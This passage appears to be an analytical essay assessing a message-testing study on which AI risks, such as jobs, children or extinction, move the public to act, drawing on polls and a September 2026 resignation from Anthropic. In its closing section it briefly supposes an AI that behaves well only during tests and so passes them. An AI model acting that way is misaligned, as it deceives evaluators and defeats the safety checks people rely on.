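Extinction came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's summary is not quite right that it did worst "across all demographics". Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality.

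Trippenbach and colleagues interpret the order as evidence that tangible risks move people more than abstract ones. The weapons theme doesn't fit this interpretation very well. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic danger that hardly any American has experienced, yet they ranked third, ahead of the much more familiar danger of mental health problems.

### What a ranking leaves out

The scores always add up to zero, as in the example, because every screen produces one best and one worst choice. Some messages must score below zero even if all of them work. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without any message, 20% after reading about jobs and 17% after reading about extinction. Extinction would lose to jobs nearly every time, although it more than tripled the number of signatures. Jobs could also come first if none of the messages persuaded anybody.

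A ranking also doesn't show how strongly people feel. In the example, 40 people choose the message about jobs as best and 10 choose the one about extinction. If four of the 40 and five of the 10 write to their representative, the less popular message produces more letters. This matters because Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise "at least some groups of the public", not everyone.

People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. Neither academics nor the general public could accurately predict how climate messages would affect tree planting. People may find it easier to predict their own reactions, but when asked to choose the "most compelling" message, they may choose the one they already agree with. Even a message they find compelling may not move them to act. Participants in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with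 political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Another weakness is that the test used only three messages for each theme. Each message was shown thousands of times, so the ranking of the 18 messages is fairly secure, but other messages on the same themes might have ranked differently. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The wording of a single message could also have lowered or raised the average for extinction. Results varied least among the messages about children, so that theme's average depends less on wording.

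Extinction warnings appear more effective in experiments that compare attitudes before and after a message, or against a control group. The Doomsday packet lowered people's trust in safety testing, and even five headlines slightly raised ratings of what AI could do. These results are consistent with the ranking, because a message can change opinions and still rank below five other themes. Neither experiment measured whether a warning about extinction leads to more action than a warning about jobs.

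A campaign group could test which AI risks move people to act by randomly sending each person on its mailing list one of three emails. The first would open with the risk to jobs, the second with the risk of extinction, and the third with neither. All three would link to the same petition. The group could count the signatures from each version, then ask everyone who signed to support a second measure aimed specifically at extinction.

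The organisations behind the study are not neutral. Blue State is a campaign agency, the Centre for Future Generations is a think tank, and the Seismic Foundation is a non-profit that campaigns on AI. In a press release for its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), published three months before the message test, Seismic already described the public as "ready to mobilize" as AI "hits home". The test therefore supported a strategy that one of its sponsors had already adopted. But the organisations had no obvious wish to play down extinction, since they accept in the paper that the danger is real and want policies to reduce it.

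### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why people might not respond to warnings about extinction, none of which were measured in the message test. They acknowledge that they are applying findings from other topics and have no direct evidence that the same processes operate for AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. In experiments on terror management theory, people reminded that they will die defend their existing view of the world more strongly. On this account, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets attention because it is bold, but most people then dismiss it.

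If thoughts of death were the main obstacle, other deadly subjects should have done badly too, but weapons of mass destruction came third. In focus groups about children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had led to news stories about chatbots. People may find it easier to think about somebody else's death than their own, but that wouldn't explain the result for weapons. The large review of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

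The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's score on some measure doubles every year. After ten years it will be about 1,000 times its starting value, but someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will predict only 11 times that value. This mistake could make the idea of AI rapidly improving itself seem far-fetched.

But fears about jobs also depend on AI improving quickly, and people readily accept those fears. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Many people also already think extinction is likely, so for them the problem can't be failing to see how AI could become powerful enough.

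The third explanation is that people engage more with information that relates to themselves. They have jobs and families, but they have never experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues use this to explain why *The Day After* worked when warnings about AI have not, since many viewers in 1983 could remember the Second World War. The researchers credit the film with changing opinion and policy, but most surveys at the time do not support that claim.

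The experiments they cite on this effect mainly concern memory, and people can remember a message better without acting on it. Participants' answers also fit personal interest only loosely. Those aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them must have been retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of relatives or of society as a whole, which suggests that a danger can move people without threatening them personally.

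A better test of this explanation would keep the subject the same and vary only the personal reference. One message could describe the end of humanity in general terms, and another what it would mean for the reader's own family. If the personal version did much better, campaigners could change how they talk about extinction instead of choosing a different subject.

### Worries in five countries

The case for starting with jobs and relationships also relies on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI. When asked about society's problems in general, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental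 health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls, including this one, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. That is close to the figures above for jobs and relationships, so the difference in the message test must come from something other than how common each worry is, such as how urgent it seems or whether people can imagine a politician fixing it.

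The survey was also meant to identify people who might take action. Participants placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 subjects, and a statistical model sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. The paper recommends two of these groups as audiences for campaigns. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, vote and sign petitions often, but mostly don't expect AI to threaten their own work. They worry about future generations, climate change and the use of AI in war. A campaign aimed at World Guardians might do better with a message about the world's future than with one about jobs.

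A follow-up in Sweden by the Seismic Foundation and the think tank Futurion (2026) found an even more negative view of AI. Swedes were most pessimistic about its effects on disinformation and unemployment, and also expected it to worsen war and terrorism. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

### Did earlier warnings fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement. They cite Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed a statement on the danger, but an international summit on AI safety that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news of Adam Raine's death led to a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide.

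Google shows these searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a large peak for one phrase makes the others look close to zero. People who fear extinction may also search for other terms, such as a scientist's name. Search data are volatile and may not predict lasting action, as noted in the paper. Still, the rise in searches for regulation after a child's death suggests interest in a remedy as well as in the story.

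A more recent poll provides stronger evidence for their view. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

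That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. About 5% of everyone else named AI. The figures are rounded, so the real difference could be larger or smaller, but thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had little effect on how voters ranked it. Some may have thought nothing could be done, and others may have expected extinction only in the distant future.

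AI looked far more important in another survey that June. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The two results are not directly comparable, because asking about the next five years probably favours a new technology over existing problems.

### A resignation in September 2026

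On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reaction to his post with reactions to earlier warnings. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. A warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million by 10 September.

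A view means the post appeared on a screen, so these numbers don't measure how many people read it or agreed with it. But the warning clearly reached well beyond people who already followed the subject. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an esoteric debate had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. In the United States, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

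Trippenbach and colleagues speculated that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with existential risk, but that now looks wrong. Their more cautious claim, that warnings about extinction don't produce sustained action, is harder to judge because Lichtenberg counts views and quotes politicians but gives no figures for petitions, donations or people joining campaign groups, which would be better measures of mobilisation.

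Polls taken after the resignation, such as the September Quinnipiac University Poll, found high concern but can't show how much of it was new. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) had already found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans surveyed by YouGov (2023) were concerned about AI ending the human race. Concern has since risen a lot among liberals, but YouGov compares 2023 with 2026, so much of the rise may have come before Coxon resigned.

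It is also unclear whether the increase in attention lasted. The interviews for the Associated Press poll on the speed of AI development ended on 28 September, less than three weeks after the resignation. The salience of nuclear war faded within several weeks of the broadcast of *The Day After*. Pollsters would need to ask voters again for their two most important issues several months later to see whether the 6% had grown.

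Over the following weeks, up to the middle of October, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House and a campaign called Team Human started to attract notice, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Public alarm may have helped bring about the accord, but governments and companies had other reasons to negotiate.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was not new, so its content probably doesn't explain why it spread further than Leike's or Sharma's. One difference was that senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A warning is more believable from people who lose something by giving it, and a short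 survey message can't reproduce that credibility.

The public mood also differed. Lichtenberg notes that opposition to data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI needs, became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against data centres in July. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

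This is the best evidence that present harms mobilise people, because protesters went out on the streets and stopped projects. It fits the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, but data centres and electricity bills were not among their six themes, so their test could not rank them. The protests may also have made people suspicious of AI companies and therefore more ready to believe Coxon.

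Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones. If an early burst of attention explains why one post succeeded after several others drew less notice, that success is little help in predicting how the next warning will do.

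### Which danger to put first

The argument for starting with present harms is mainly political. Politicians rarely confront a powerful industry over an issue few voters care about, and more voters can be persuaded to care about harms to their children or jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues think some of the resulting laws would also reduce the risk of extinction. For example, public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one cause.

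They acknowledge that a campaign about present harms may not lead to broader rules. A government might satisfy worried parents by setting an age limit for chatbots, and it could respond to lost jobs with retraining, but neither would affect a company trying to build superintelligence. Blocking a data centre in one town may only move it to another. We can't tell from the message test how often such campaigns would lead to broader rules, because participants weren't asked which policies they wanted.

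The argument for telling voters plainly about the extinction risk depends on which policy they are asked to support. If safety tests could reliably identify dangerous systems, it might not matter whether voters supported testing out of concern for children or fear of extinction. But an AI that behaves well only during tests could pass them. People who think this is likely want governments to prevent companies from building superintelligence at all, which is hard to justify to voters without explaining the extinction risk.

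Plain speaking is also a matter of honesty. In his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Campaigners who talk about jobs because extinction polls badly are open to a similar complaint, unless they care about both problems and say so. Headlines about extinction don't seem to make people care less about AI's present harms, so a campaign may be able to discuss both.

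But a frightening claim still needs a response people can support. Forlini objected that Coxon's post left the public anxious and unsure what to do. According to Witte's theory, people in that situation try to control their fear rather than the danger. CBS News found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners for a complete halt therefore have to persuade people that a halt is necessary, as well as that AI is dangerous. Most of the public already supports independent safety standards.
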